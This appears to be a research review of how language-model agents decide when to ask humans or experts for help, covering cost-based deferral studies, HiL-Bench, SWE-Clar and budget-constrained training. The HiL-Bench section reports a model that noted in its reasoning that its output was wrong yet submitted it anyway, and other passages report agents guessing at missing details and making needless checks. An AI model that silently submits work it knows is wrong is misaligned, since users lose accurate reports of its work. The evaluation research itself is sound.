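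The models asked for help more often when they were less confident. With no penalty for waiting, they asked on 38% to 98% of the questions in their least confident tenth and on 0% to 52% in their most confident tenth. But the expert's stated accuracy had little effect on how often they asked. When asking carried no penalty and that accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, the best policy would have raised the help rate by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6.

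In an earlier experiment that supports the finding about confidence, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*) altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B to make it more or less confident. From the strongest push down to the strongest push up, the share of questions it declined to answer fell from 66.5% to 7.0%. They also told models to pass a question to an all-knowing helper whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o passed on more questions as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it passed on half the questions at a threshold of only about 46%. Models can therefore roughly follow a threshold given in the prompt, whereas in the experiment with the paid expert they had to work out the threshold from the accuracy and the costs.

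### Reading the numbers without using them

To find where the calculation failed, You and colleagues replaced the knowledge questions with prompts that stated the model's accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the cost of asking. If those were 70%, 80% and 0.2, asking would score 0.6 on average and answering 0.7, so the model should answer.

The seven models picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time and read the cost correctly at least 97.4% of the time. Six of them identified the expert's accuracy on every trial. Some models often failed to pick their own accuracy out of the prompt, with scores ranging from 53.7% to 100%. The models chose the better action on only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials, on a test where always asking or always answering would score 50%. When the prompt gave both expected scores, so that only a comparison remained, they were right 83.4% to 99.7% of the time,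 so most of the difficulty was in combining the numbers into expected scores.

The test gave the models little chance to combine confidence and cost, because the researchers switched reasoning off and the models had to reply with a single label. Qwen3.5-9B improved when it could reason about stated costs, which suggests that some of these models would do better if they were allowed to reason. But the chance to reason is not always enough. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, a paper submitted to a 2026 conference, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could write out their reasoning before answering a question or declining. In a sample of 100 responses to science questions, only 4 calculated an expected value, all correctly. When the task was a plain gamble on which of four boxes held a prize, 95 of 100 responses calculated one. These older models could use the method but rarely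 did when they also had to solve a problem.

Putting the finished calculation into the prompt can make models worse at answering the questions themselves. When You and colleagues added a table of expected scores to science questions, the accuracy of the three models they tested fell by 5.6 to 35.6 points. Unrelated text of the same length lowered accuracy much less.

### Training the choice or taking it away

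You et al. then fine-tuned three of the small models to choose between answering and asking, using three training methods. On new questions with similar costs, average regret fell by 59% to 87%, from 0.10–0.13 points per question to 0.02–0.04.

In one control, Qwen3-4B was trained on prompts whose stated accuracies and costs did not match the choices it was learning to make, so it could not learn what the numbers meant. Regret still fell by 56%, compared with 80% for the same method with the correct numbers. More than half of the improvement can therefore come from the model learning to ask more or less often in general.

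The trained models also became less consistent. Asking an expert who is 95% accurate and costs 0.25 scores 0.70 on average, the same as asking one who is 80% accurate and costs 0.10. The researchers put equivalent conditions like these in groups of three and measured the share of groups in which a model's choices differed. It rose from 5–10% before training to 11–31% after. Some of this increase may have come from the models responding more to the expert's accuracy and cost, since a model that always asks is perfectly consistent. But the conditions in these groups were about 10 points away from the model's threshold, so at least one choice in every inconsistent group was clearly wrong.

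At waiting costs of 0.4 to 0.7, which were higher than any used in training, regret fell after training for two models but rose for SmolLM3-3B.

A simpler remedy is to let an ordinary program decide when to ask for help. In a separate test on 2,000 trivia questions, eight small models either answered or requested the answer from Qwen3-32B, which was right about 64% of the time. A program then applied the cost rule to the same stored answers, using each model's calibrated confidence on each question. Averaged over 18 combinations of cost and wording, the program scored 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices.

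The program did just as well when it used each model's average accuracy on earlier questions instead of the confidence scores. The gain was 0.19 to 0.28 points. For some models, using confidence in the individual question made the result slightly worse.

The costs in the test explain some of this. Asking for help cost up to 1.5 points, but in a third of the conditions, answering alone carried the cost instead. In 7 of the 18 conditions, the rule gives the same choice at every possible level of confidence, so no uncertainty signal could have improved on the average. The signal was also weak. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 9, and Gemma-4-E4B's calibrated confidence was the same for every question.

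A good uncertainty signal could have helped substantially. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers, the expert has a 64% chance of being right on any question, and asking costs 0.1. Always asking scores 0.54 per question, while a perfect trigger that asked only when the model didn't know the answer would score 0.72. The result therefore shows that a trigger can beat a model's own judgement just by accounting for costs correctly, not that uncertainty triggers are useless. A designer should also compare the trigger with a fixed choice of whether to ask for each helper and cost. ReDAct's results are consistent with this, since deferring at random steps brought most of the improvement.

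### Newer models and the opposite mistake

The detailed tests used mostly small models, but You and colleagues also ran a simpler version on 46 models from nine developers, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. The expert was 80% accurate and charged no fixed fee. At the highest waiting cost, where asking is always the worse choice, 28 of the models asked on more than 5% of questions and 16 asked on more than half, even at the low end of the margin of error. The models answered in different formats, and some were given only 100 questions at each cost, so the results are better evidence that the mistake is widespread than of how the models rank.

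Other experiments have found that some models ask for help too rarely. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining, and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong one. At that penalty, a model should answer only when it is at least 99% confident. The models almost never declined, even on very hard questions. When an external rule used the penalty and the models' stated confidence to decide whether to answer, the average score of all ten models rose on the hardest set.

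The two results are compatible because in both cases the models' behaviour barely changed with the costs. A model that habitually asks or habitually answers therefore keeps doing so even when this produces a net loss.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They offered models coding jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, and the losses came from overconfidence in those estimates. However, the stakes were the same for every job, so a model could do well without adjusting to costs. The researchers also inferred each model's attitude to risk from its decisions, which makes it easier for those decisions to look rational.

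The best recent model can do the whole calculation when the prompt supplies all the information it needs. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested seven models on 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about whether to rely on, check or help an unreliable partner. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios. The other six did so in 56.5% to 81.5%, and their typical error was checking unnecessarily. In 32 scenarios where checking first was not worthwhile, Claude Sonnet 5 checked in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Across all the models, 61 of 108 needless checks could not have changed any later decision.

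In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probability that the partner was reliable, but this did not consistently help. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones.

These scenarios specify how the partner behaves and what each action costs. The two main studies also state the costs, and they offer only a choice between acting and asking. By contrast, a person who tells an agent to rebook a flight doesn't state the cost of a question or a wrong booking, and the agent may not realize it has anything to ask.

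## How well agents notice missing information during long tasks

An agent has to notice that information is missing before it can decide whether to ask for it. In a short problem, the wording often shows that a detail is missing. *ClarEval* (2026), a test built from short programming problems, includes a request to "organize" a list, and a good model asks whether that means sorting it and in what order. In a long task, the request may look complete until the agent opens the database and finds seven columns that could each be the "overall" rating.

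If an agent guesses which column to use and continues, every later step depends on that guess, and some wrong guesses also cause damage along the way. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* found that unclear targets were the main reason agents acted on the wrong object, and that signs that an action could cause widespread damage had little effect on their behaviour.

### HiL-Bench

Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI built HiL-Bench to test whether agents notice gaps in the information they are given. Its 300 tasks come from two existing benchmarks whose instructions were complete. Half require changing a large code project, and half require querying a database to answer a question. Annotators altered the tasks to create 1,131 gaps, or 3.8 per task on average. In 42% of the gaps, a necessary value is missing, as when a query has to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick". Another 36%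 are ambiguities, such as "countries in the Middle East". The other 22% are contradictions, as when a request for statistics on northern California schools names schools in the south.

Each gap had to be realistic, fit the task and make the result wrong if filled incorrectly. It also had to have one exact answer that the agent could not guess, find in its files or work out from the answer to another gap. Trinh and colleagues rejected gaps that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as retrying three times. Reviewers checked every task in five or six rounds. A task qualified only if the reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking, and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time when given all the answers.

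The prompt tells the agent that a knowledgeable person is available. The language model Llama-3.3-70B plays this person and replies "irrelevant question" to any question that doesn't target missing information. If a question covers two pieces of missing information, the model gives the answer for only one of them, and it doesn't answer very broad questions.

To check that the gaps emerge during the work, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the databases. It could still ask questions, but it resolved 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% with access. Removing access affected contradictions least, since they often appear in the request itself.

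In the main test, an agent passed a task if at least one of three runs succeeded. Ask-F1 combines recall, shown in the column for gaps resolved, with precision, shown in the column for relevant questions.

| Model and type of task | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps resolved | Relevant questions | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 4.5 |
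| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coding | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4, coding | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, coding | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 1.5 |

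Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved far more gaps in the database tasks than in the coding tasks, while the two GPT models resolved few in either. Trinh and colleagues suggest that coding tasks rely more on general engineering practice, so models fall back on common patterns even when they are wrong for the project.

### How the models failed

The GPT models asked too few questions to succeed. A database task has about four gaps and each question can resolve only one, so an agent that asks 1.7 questions will usually leave some unresolved. The models filled the remaining gaps with assumptions. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to find "stable economic conditions" and used a column called economic_resilience, even though the notes listed it as missing from the production database. In another run, it had to find mentorship badges but searched for badges of any kind.

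Claude Opus 4.6 asked more questions per coding task than there were information gaps, but only about a quarter of the questions were relevant. Trinh and colleagues describe it as a model that detects uncertainty without resolving it. They cite one category of failures on database tasks. In 9 of 20 such failures (45%) from runs where the model could not ask questions, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck or that its output was wrong, but submitted the output anyway. When it could ask, this happened in 8 of 20, compared with 12 of 34 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 11 of 35 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These samples are too small to show that the pattern is specific to Claude.

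On database tasks, a helper changed how Gemini 3.1 Pro failed more than it changed how the other models failed. Without a helper, Gemini often explored until its steps ran out and never ran the query that mattered, which accounted for 28 of its 50 tool-use failures. With a helper, it had 17 tool-use failures, only 3 of them of this kind. Most of the remaining failures were calls with the wrong details, which fell from 19 to 14. On coding tasks, the helper did not have this effect.

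Trinh and colleagues argue that training gives each model family a stable pattern of failure, but the GPT family's pattern soon changed. GPT-5.5, which they tested later, resolved 53% of gaps across both kinds of task, compared with 25% for GPT-5.4, and its pass rate was 29%, compared with 9%. The share of relevant questions was 53% for both models.

### Whether judgement is the bottleneck

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the models can do the work and lack only the judgement of when to ask. The large drop from full-information performance is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because, by design, an agent that misses one gap nearly always fails the task. An agent with an independent 61.2% chance of resolving each gap would resolve all four gaps in a task 14% of the time. It would resolve all four in at least one of three runs about 36% of the time, close to the 39.3% of database tasks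 that Claude Opus 4.6 passed. By the same calculation, an agent that resolves 80% of gaps would pass 79% of tasks if it made no other mistakes. A moderate improvement in noticing gaps can therefore double the pass rate.

The helper's strictness also lowers the scores. In a validation test, it recognized 91% of the questions that human annotators judged relevant, so an agent that asks one good question about each of four gaps has about a 69% chance of getting all four answers. The agent can rephrase a rejected question, but the reply "irrelevant question" suggests that the detail doesn't matter. A person would be more likely to ask what the agent meant, or to give a partial answer to a broad question. The benchmark may therefore count some poorly phrased questions as poor judgement.

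In everyday work, agents can fill many gaps with a sensible default and others by reading further. HiL-Bench excludes both kinds, so it measures how often agents miss gaps that require a question, but not how common such gaps are. The case for poor judgement is strongest for the early GPT models, because a more generous helper could not have answered questions they never asked.

### Training a model to notice gaps

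Trinh and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, with the rewards described earlier for relevant questions and discovered gaps. They trained it separately on 120 database tasks and 120 coding tasks and tested it on 30 new tasks of each kind. After training, it resolved more gaps, asked a larger share of relevant questions and passed more tasks. Training on one kind of task also improved its results on the other, though by less.

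They interpret this transfer as evidence that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it can't resolve. A simpler explanation is that it learned roughly how many questions to ask and how to phrase them, since both kinds of task contain three to five gaps and use the same helper. Tests on tasks with no gaps would help separate these explanations, because a model with the general skill should not ask questions there. With only 30 test tasks of each kind, one task changes the pass rate by 3.3 points, so small gains from transfer are also uncertain.

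### When the answer arrives

An agent may notice a gap too late for the answer to help much. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured this effect in over 6,000 runs, using 84 task variants and four models from late 2025. The researchers removed a detail from each task and disabled the agent's ability to ask. They then sent the agent the detail after it had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model needed with full instructions.

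In the table, success means that at least one of three attempts succeeded. The goal is what the user wants produced, an input is a data source or location, and a constraint is a rule or limit. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tests code repair.

| Missing detail | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
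| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

The paper concludes that clarifying the goal loses nearly all its value after 10% of the run, while clarifying an input stays useful until about 50%. The result for goals comes from MCP-Atlas, where a fully informed agent needs only 6 to 20 actions, so an answer at 10% arrives after the first or second action. In one task, the user wanted a file for a spreadsheet, but the models produced JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs, unless they learned early that the user wanted CSV. On SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, clarifying the goal at 90% of the run still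 raised success by 25 points, compared with 40 points at 10%.

The table mostly contradicts another claim in the paper's summary, that answers given after the midpoint lead to worse results than no answer. Late answers beat no answer in every SWE-Bench Pro row. The clearest harm is in the MCP-Atlas input tasks at the 90% point, where the difference is about two cases out of 28. On TheAgentCompany, a set of simulated office tasks, agents succeeded so rarely even with full information that timing made little difference.

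The researchers explain the decline with an upper limit. Let V(0) be the value of an answer at the start and C(t) the share of actions up to time t that depended on the missing detail. Then the value of the answer at time t is

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t)).

If an answer at the start would have raised the agent's chance of success by 40 percentage points, and half of its actions so far depended on the missing detail, an answer now can add at most 20 points. This calculation assumes that the agent can't undo those actions. Agents can often rewrite code, which may be why late answers remained useful in code repair.

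Late answers also waste work. On TheAgentCompany, the share of actions before the answer that a fully informed agent would have skipped rose from 0% when the answer came 10% of the way through the task to 21.7% when it came 90% of the way through. This share overstates the waste because some of those actions taught the agent something useful.

In a separate test, three of the models each ran 100 sessions in which they could ask their own questions. The prompt warned them that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The tasks came from TheAgentCompany, so the test shows that the models asked late but not that asking late caused them to fail. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5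 in 11%, although Claude asked less often and later.

### A separate agent to look for gaps

A second agent can help catch missing information earlier. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tested this on real software issues with details removed. One agent watched the history of the work for missing information while another explored the project and edited the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair resolved 69.4% of the issues, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article on the revised study, reports that the agent resolved 54.8% without asking and 70.4% with full instructions. The single agent that could ask therefore closed about two-fifths of the gap between those two results, and the pair closed nearly all of it.

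The pair also judged well when to ask. It asked questions on 68.8% of the issues, about three on each. It solved 76.9% of the others, almost the same as the 77.6% solved by the agent that could not ask. These figures imply that the answers raised success from about 44% to 66% on the issues it asked about. The pair asked 85% of its questions in the early and middle stages of the work, while the single-agent version asked 43.9% of its questions late. With another model, Kimi K2.6, the pair also solved 69.4% of all issues, but it asked questions on 87% of them, almost nine on each.

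The issues came from SWE-bench Verified, which Trinh and colleagues avoided because leading models have memorized many of its problems. A model that remembers the original issue can fill a gap without noticing it, which improves the results of the agent that can't ask and leaves less room for questions to help. The method may also miss gaps in other settings. *CONTRA* (2026) compared ways of choosing questions for programming problems, using models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that the method often missed necessary questions.

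### The models of late 2026

By late 2026, the best models noticed missing information far more often. Muse Wonder 1.0 is first in Scale Labs' current *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking, with 79.7% of tasks passed, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3%. GPT-6 Astra passed 65.3%, compared with 9.7% for GPT-5.4, and Gemini 4 Argon passed 62.0%, compared with 35.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 38.3% in this ranking but 24% in the original paper, so scores are comparable only within the ranking.

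By the earlier calculation, a pass rate near 80% means resolving roughly four gaps in five. But the pass rate doesn't penalize irrelevant questions, so part of the gain could come from asking more of them. Part could also come from practice, since two-thirds of the tasks are public and the training experiment showed that a model can improve on this kind of task.

Agents' remaining failures on HiL-Bench now give better evidence than in April of how well agents notice missing information. Scale Labs reports that Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in a newer version of SWE-Bench Pro, the source of HiL-Bench's coding tasks. It passed 57.0% of HiL-Bench's tasks. The two tests used different agent software, and half of HiL-Bench's tasks are database tasks, but weak coding skill probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

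Writing new software is a harder test, because the client may have dozens of unstated wishes. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent reads the files and interviews a simulated client for as long as it chooses, then writes the software without further help. A separate copy of the agent answers questions about what the client wanted. A task succeeds only if the software passes every test.

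| Model | Tasks completed | Score on questions about the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% |

Each completion rate has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The other three models tested had completion rates of 49% to 55%.

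Li and colleagues also tested the two lowest-scoring models in the table with no interview and with the full requirements. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of tasks without an interview, 49% with one and 75% with the full requirements. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39% and 71%. The interviews recovered between half and two-thirds of the drop in completion caused by missing information, and about a quarter of tasks failed even with the full requirements. Unlike on HiL-Bench, a substantial share of failures on SWE-Clar is due to the difficulty of the work itself.

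Most of the models in SWE-Clar stopped asking too soon. When they ended their interviews, they had fully uncovered only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the initial request, averaged over typical conversations. They inferred some of the others from the files. The models also later misdescribed 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

Li and colleagues then let GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash keep asking questions while they wrote the code. Completion fell from 49% to 26% for Luna and from 39% to 13% for Flash, and both models answered fewer questions about the requirements correctly. Li and colleagues suggest that the models confused old assumptions with new answers. Alternatively, a model that can ask later may start coding before it knows enough.

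HiL-Bench showed that agents need to explore before they can notice what information is missing, and the SWE-Clar agents could explore before they wrote anything. At least for these two models, reading the files, then asking questions, then building seems to work better than asking along the way. Asking before building won't catch every missing requirement, though. In the real Upwork conversations behind the tasks, about 30% of the requirements missing from the initial request came up after the first quarter of the conversation.

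## Training language-model agents to request help within a budget

It is easy to train a model to ask more or fewer questions, but harder to train it to ask at the right moments, because the training data rarely show which moments were right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju could label every example because their prompts stated the model's accuracy, and Scale Labs could reward relevant questions because annotators had listed the gaps in HiL-Bench's tasks. Ordinary work comes with no stated accuracy or list of gaps. Whether a request was worthwhile also depends on the budget and on how many requests the agent will make later, since a request worth making when five remain may be wasteful when only one remains.

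A developer can instead reward or penalize each request and let the model learn by trial and error, but small changes in the amount can have large effects. Suppose completing a task earns 1 point and each request raises the chance of completing it by 20 percentage points. With a bonus of 0.02 per request, the model gains by asking even when the answer is useless, so it learns to ask at every step. Asking is still worthwhile with a penalty of 0.19 but never with a penalty of 0.21. Each trial also takes up the helper's time.

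Li and colleagues fine-tuned a question-answering model on example conversations that included clarification requests, but it never asked for clarification in the test. They then added a reward for asking about ambiguous questions and a penalty for asking about clear ones or failing to ask about ambiguous ones. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version asked about 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones, but the method required a label for every question. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports that a bonus for questions that repaired gaps in what the user had said did not affect success. Training compared groups of attempts at the same task, and the bonus changed the training signal in only 2% to 7% of the groups.

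### Predicting failure

In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a way to avoid most of this trial and error. Their agent was a small language model, either GPT-4o-mini or a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, that did household tasks in a simulated home described in text. In the easier tasks, it fetched an object and put it somewhere. In the harder ones, a person gave an ambiguous hint about the object and might move it. When the agent asked for help, either a better model chose the next action, or a search program generated up to five actions and picked the most promising one. For the Llama agent, the better model was another Llama of the same size, fine-tuned on ideal solutions.

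Min and colleagues first trained a predictor to estimate, from the current state, the agent's chance of completing the task. They trained it on states from earlier runs, labelled by whether the run succeeded. The agent can then give up if the estimate falls below a threshold. With GPT-4o-mini, this rule was right on about 90% of the harder tasks, while always giving up would have been right on 78%. The reported rates fit a test of 40 tasks in which the agent could complete 9, and the rule let 13 continue, including all 9. The rule used the lowest estimate from any point before the final step, so the result doesn't show how early the agent could have stopped.

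The same predictor often did badly at deciding when to make individual requests. When the estimate fell below the threshold, the helper took one step and the estimate rose, so the small model took over again. It soon ran into difficulty again, and control switched back and forth without much progress. With GPT-4o as the helper, GPT-4o-mini completed 30% of the harder tasks with 0.9 requests per task when the predictor chose the steps, and 48% with 1.2 requests when the steps were chosen at random. The predictor sometimes did better than random requests. With the search program as the helper, one threshold setting reached 50% with 2.5 requests, while random requests reached 33% with 3.9.

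A low estimate shows that the agent is in trouble, but not whether one step of help would get it out.

### Finding the right price

Min and colleagues ran the agent on the training tasks and let the helper take over at random steps. They used seven rates of help, from never to always, with three runs at each rate. From these runs they estimated how often each state led to each possible next state, with and without help.

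Let r be the price of a request, and let a completed task be worth 1. From any state, the agent's expected net score is S − rM, where S is its chance of completing the task and M is the number of requests it expects to make from then on. Dynamic programming computes both numbers by working backwards from the end of the task, where the outcome is known, and choosing the better action in each state. The agent can return to earlier states, so the program repeats the calculation until the numbers settle. If asking now increases the expected number of requests, the agent should ask when

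r < (S with help − S without help) ÷ (M with help − M without help).

A request for help raises the net score only if the penalty per request is smaller than the gain in success per extra request. The request count with help, M, includes the current request and any later ones. The paper's formula also multiplies each request count by a probability of success, but the simpler condition given here follows directly from the net score.

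Suppose a robot is looking for a toy. At the start, it has a 50% chance of going to the right room without help and a 90% chance with help. In the right room, it finds the toy 90% of the time alone and always with help. In the wrong room, it finds the toy 10% of the time alone and 30% with help. Help in the room therefore raises its chance of finding the toy by 10 percentage points if the room is right and 20 if it is wrong.

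If the penalty per request is 0.25, the robot shouldn't ask in either room. It should ask at the start, because one extra request there raises its chance of success from 50% to 82%, a gain of 0.32. If the penalty is 0.15, it should also ask in the wrong room. Its chance of success is then 84% with help at the start and 60% without, and the expected numbers of requests are 1.1 and 0.5. The gain per extra request is 0.24 ÷ 0.6, or 0.40, so it should still ask at the start.

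| Price per request | Where the robot asks | Tasks completed | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.32 | Nowhere | 50% | 0 |
| 0.20 to 0.32 | At the start | 82% | 1 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | At the start and in the wrong room | 84% | 1.1 |
| Below 0.10 | Everywhere | 93% | 2 |

If the robot asked for help only when its chance of success was very low, it would ask only when it was in the wrong room. It would complete 60% of tasks with 0.5 requests per task. Asking at the start of a random half of the tasks would take the same number of requests and complete 66%.

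To meet a budget, the program tries different penalties per request until the expected number of requests is right. For one request per task, any penalty between 0.20 and 0.32 works. The expected number changes in jumps, so no penalty gives half a request per task, but the jumps are smaller when there are many states. Each calculation takes minutes and needs no new runs, so the same records can serve many budgets. Min and colleagues then fine-tuned a language model to reproduce the program's choices, so that it could also decide in states missing from the records.

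### Eight requests or one

The table shows the results for the Llama agent with the better model as its helper. Each kind of task had 40 test tasks, so one task changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

| When the agent gets help | Harder tasks completed | Requests per task | Easier tasks completed | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30.0% | 0 | 35.0% | 0 |
| At random steps, lower rate | 47.5% | 1.1 | 37.5% | 0.6 |
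| At random steps, higher rate | 50.0% | 2.9 | 50.0% | 1.5 |
| When the predictor's estimate is low, lower rate | 42.5% | 1.0 | 32.5% | 0.6 |
| When the predictor's estimate is low, higher rate | 42.5% | 1.8 | 57.5% | 3.2 |
| Trained, high price | 47.5% | 0.4 | 47.5% | 1.2 |
| Trained, middle price | 62.5% | 1.0 | 60.0% | 1.6 |
| Trained, low price | 60.0% | 2.2 | 64.9% | 2.9 |
| At every step | 67.5% | 7.8 | 60.0% | 4.6 |

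On the harder tasks, an agent that made one well-timed request completed only two fewer tasks than one that got help at all eight steps, and six more than one that asked at random. The advantage over random requests almost disappeared when the search program was the helper. The trained agent then completed 45% of tasks and the agent asking at random completed 43%, both with 1.4 requests per task.

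The budget was a forecast of how often the agent would request help, and on the harder tasks the agent exceeded it. At the middle penalty per request, the program predicted 0.8 requests per task and the agent made 1.0. At the low penalty, the program predicted 1.1 and the agent made 2.2. Min and colleagues also found that frequent help put the small model in states unlike those it was trained on, where it chose invalid actions.

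Gathering the records would have required the helper to take roughly 100,000 steps, given 21 runs for each of 1,000 tasks, about ten steps per run, and help on about half of those steps. That is practical for a model but not for a person.

*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) describes ARIA, a system that also puts a price on each request but uses a much simpler description of the agent's situation. It records only the stage of the work, whether the latest output contained an error, and whether the agent has already had advice. This gives 24 possible states, and ARIA learns from the outcomes of past tasks in which states to ask for help. A stronger model gives written advice while a cheaper one stays in control. On software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, the cheaper model (Gemini 3 Flash) completed 18% of tasks alone for $11.48, the stronger one (Gemini 3.1 Pro) completed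 62% for $45.90, and ARIA completed 48% for $22.09. ARIA balanced success and cost better than a system that got roughly the same amount of advice at random moments.

### Rewarding the questions themselves

Requests to a person also need good wording. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained a model to write questions about incomplete bug reports. A separate coding agent then received the answers and tried to fix the bug. Rewarding the model for successful fixes would have required running the coding agent, for up to 30 steps, after every set of questions, and would not have shown which question helped. Vijayvargiya and colleagues instead scored the questions on four properties:

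- Redundancy: the answer is not already in the report.
- Diversity: the questions differ from one another and from those asked about other bugs.
- Answerability: the answer appears in the complete report, as a sign that the user could supply it.
- Relevance: the question concerns a kind of information that tends to matter.

The reward is the average of the four scores, but a set of questions that fails one check scores zero on the later ones. The relevance weights came from 700 attempts to fix bugs using bug reports with parts removed. Error messages and other descriptions of the failure had the largest weight, 0.34, and links to outside sources had the smallest, 0.065. The margins of error overlapped, so the ranking is uncertain.

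Researchers trained Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model, first on 3,000 example sets of questions and then by reinforcement learning on 1,000 reports. They then tested it on 250 incomplete reports, with GPT-5 simulating the user.

| Source of the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
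| Trained without the relevance score | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| Trained without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| Trained on examples only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| Complete report, no questions | 41.6% | 0 |

The trained model fixed only three more bugs than GPT-5, so its main gain was asking 41% fewer questions. About 37% of each model's questions were answerable, so the trained model got roughly 1.1 useful answers per report and GPT-5 got 1.9. The trained model seems to have done as well with fewer answers because its questions were about more important things. About 26% of them concerned the error itself, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. For a bug that put unwanted spaces in a PDF, the trained model asked for screenshots, an example and the software versions. GPT-5 asked whether the spaces came from explicit characters or from the typesetting program, which few users would know.

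When the answerability score was left out of training, the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, but the success rate fell by 12 points. Unanswerable questions may distract the coding agent, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest, but a three-point increase in their share is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

The reward has no explicit penalty for each question. A weak extra question lowers the average scores, which encourages the model to stop asking, but a developer can't use this to set a budget. The model also asks all its questions before starting work, so it can't ask about gaps that emerge later.

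### A price that adjusts during training

In *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, Rajput and Vogelstein (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to keep to an average budget of questions, which it can ask at any turn. The model reads a short programming problem with a faulty description and either asks a question or submits its code. After every batch of 32 problems, the training program compares the average number of questions with the budget and changes the penalty per question by a tenth of the difference. If the budget is 0.75 questions per problem and the model asked 1.25, the penalty rises by 0.05. If the model asks fewer questions than the budget allows, the penalty falls, but never below zero. The program counts each question in a message separately, so the model can't avoid the penalty by combining them.

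Before training, the model's code passed 69.0% of tests on average, and it asked 0.86 questions per problem. Two training runs with a budget of 0.75 questions per problem produced models that passed 76.1% and 74.8% of tests while asking 0.78 and 0.72 questions, respectively. With a budget of 0.5, the model asked about half as many questions as before training and passed about as many tests. With budgets of 0 and 0.25, it performed worse than before training and asked more questions than either budget allowed. The training budget affects how often the model asks for help, but nothing enforces the limit afterward, so the model can exceed it.

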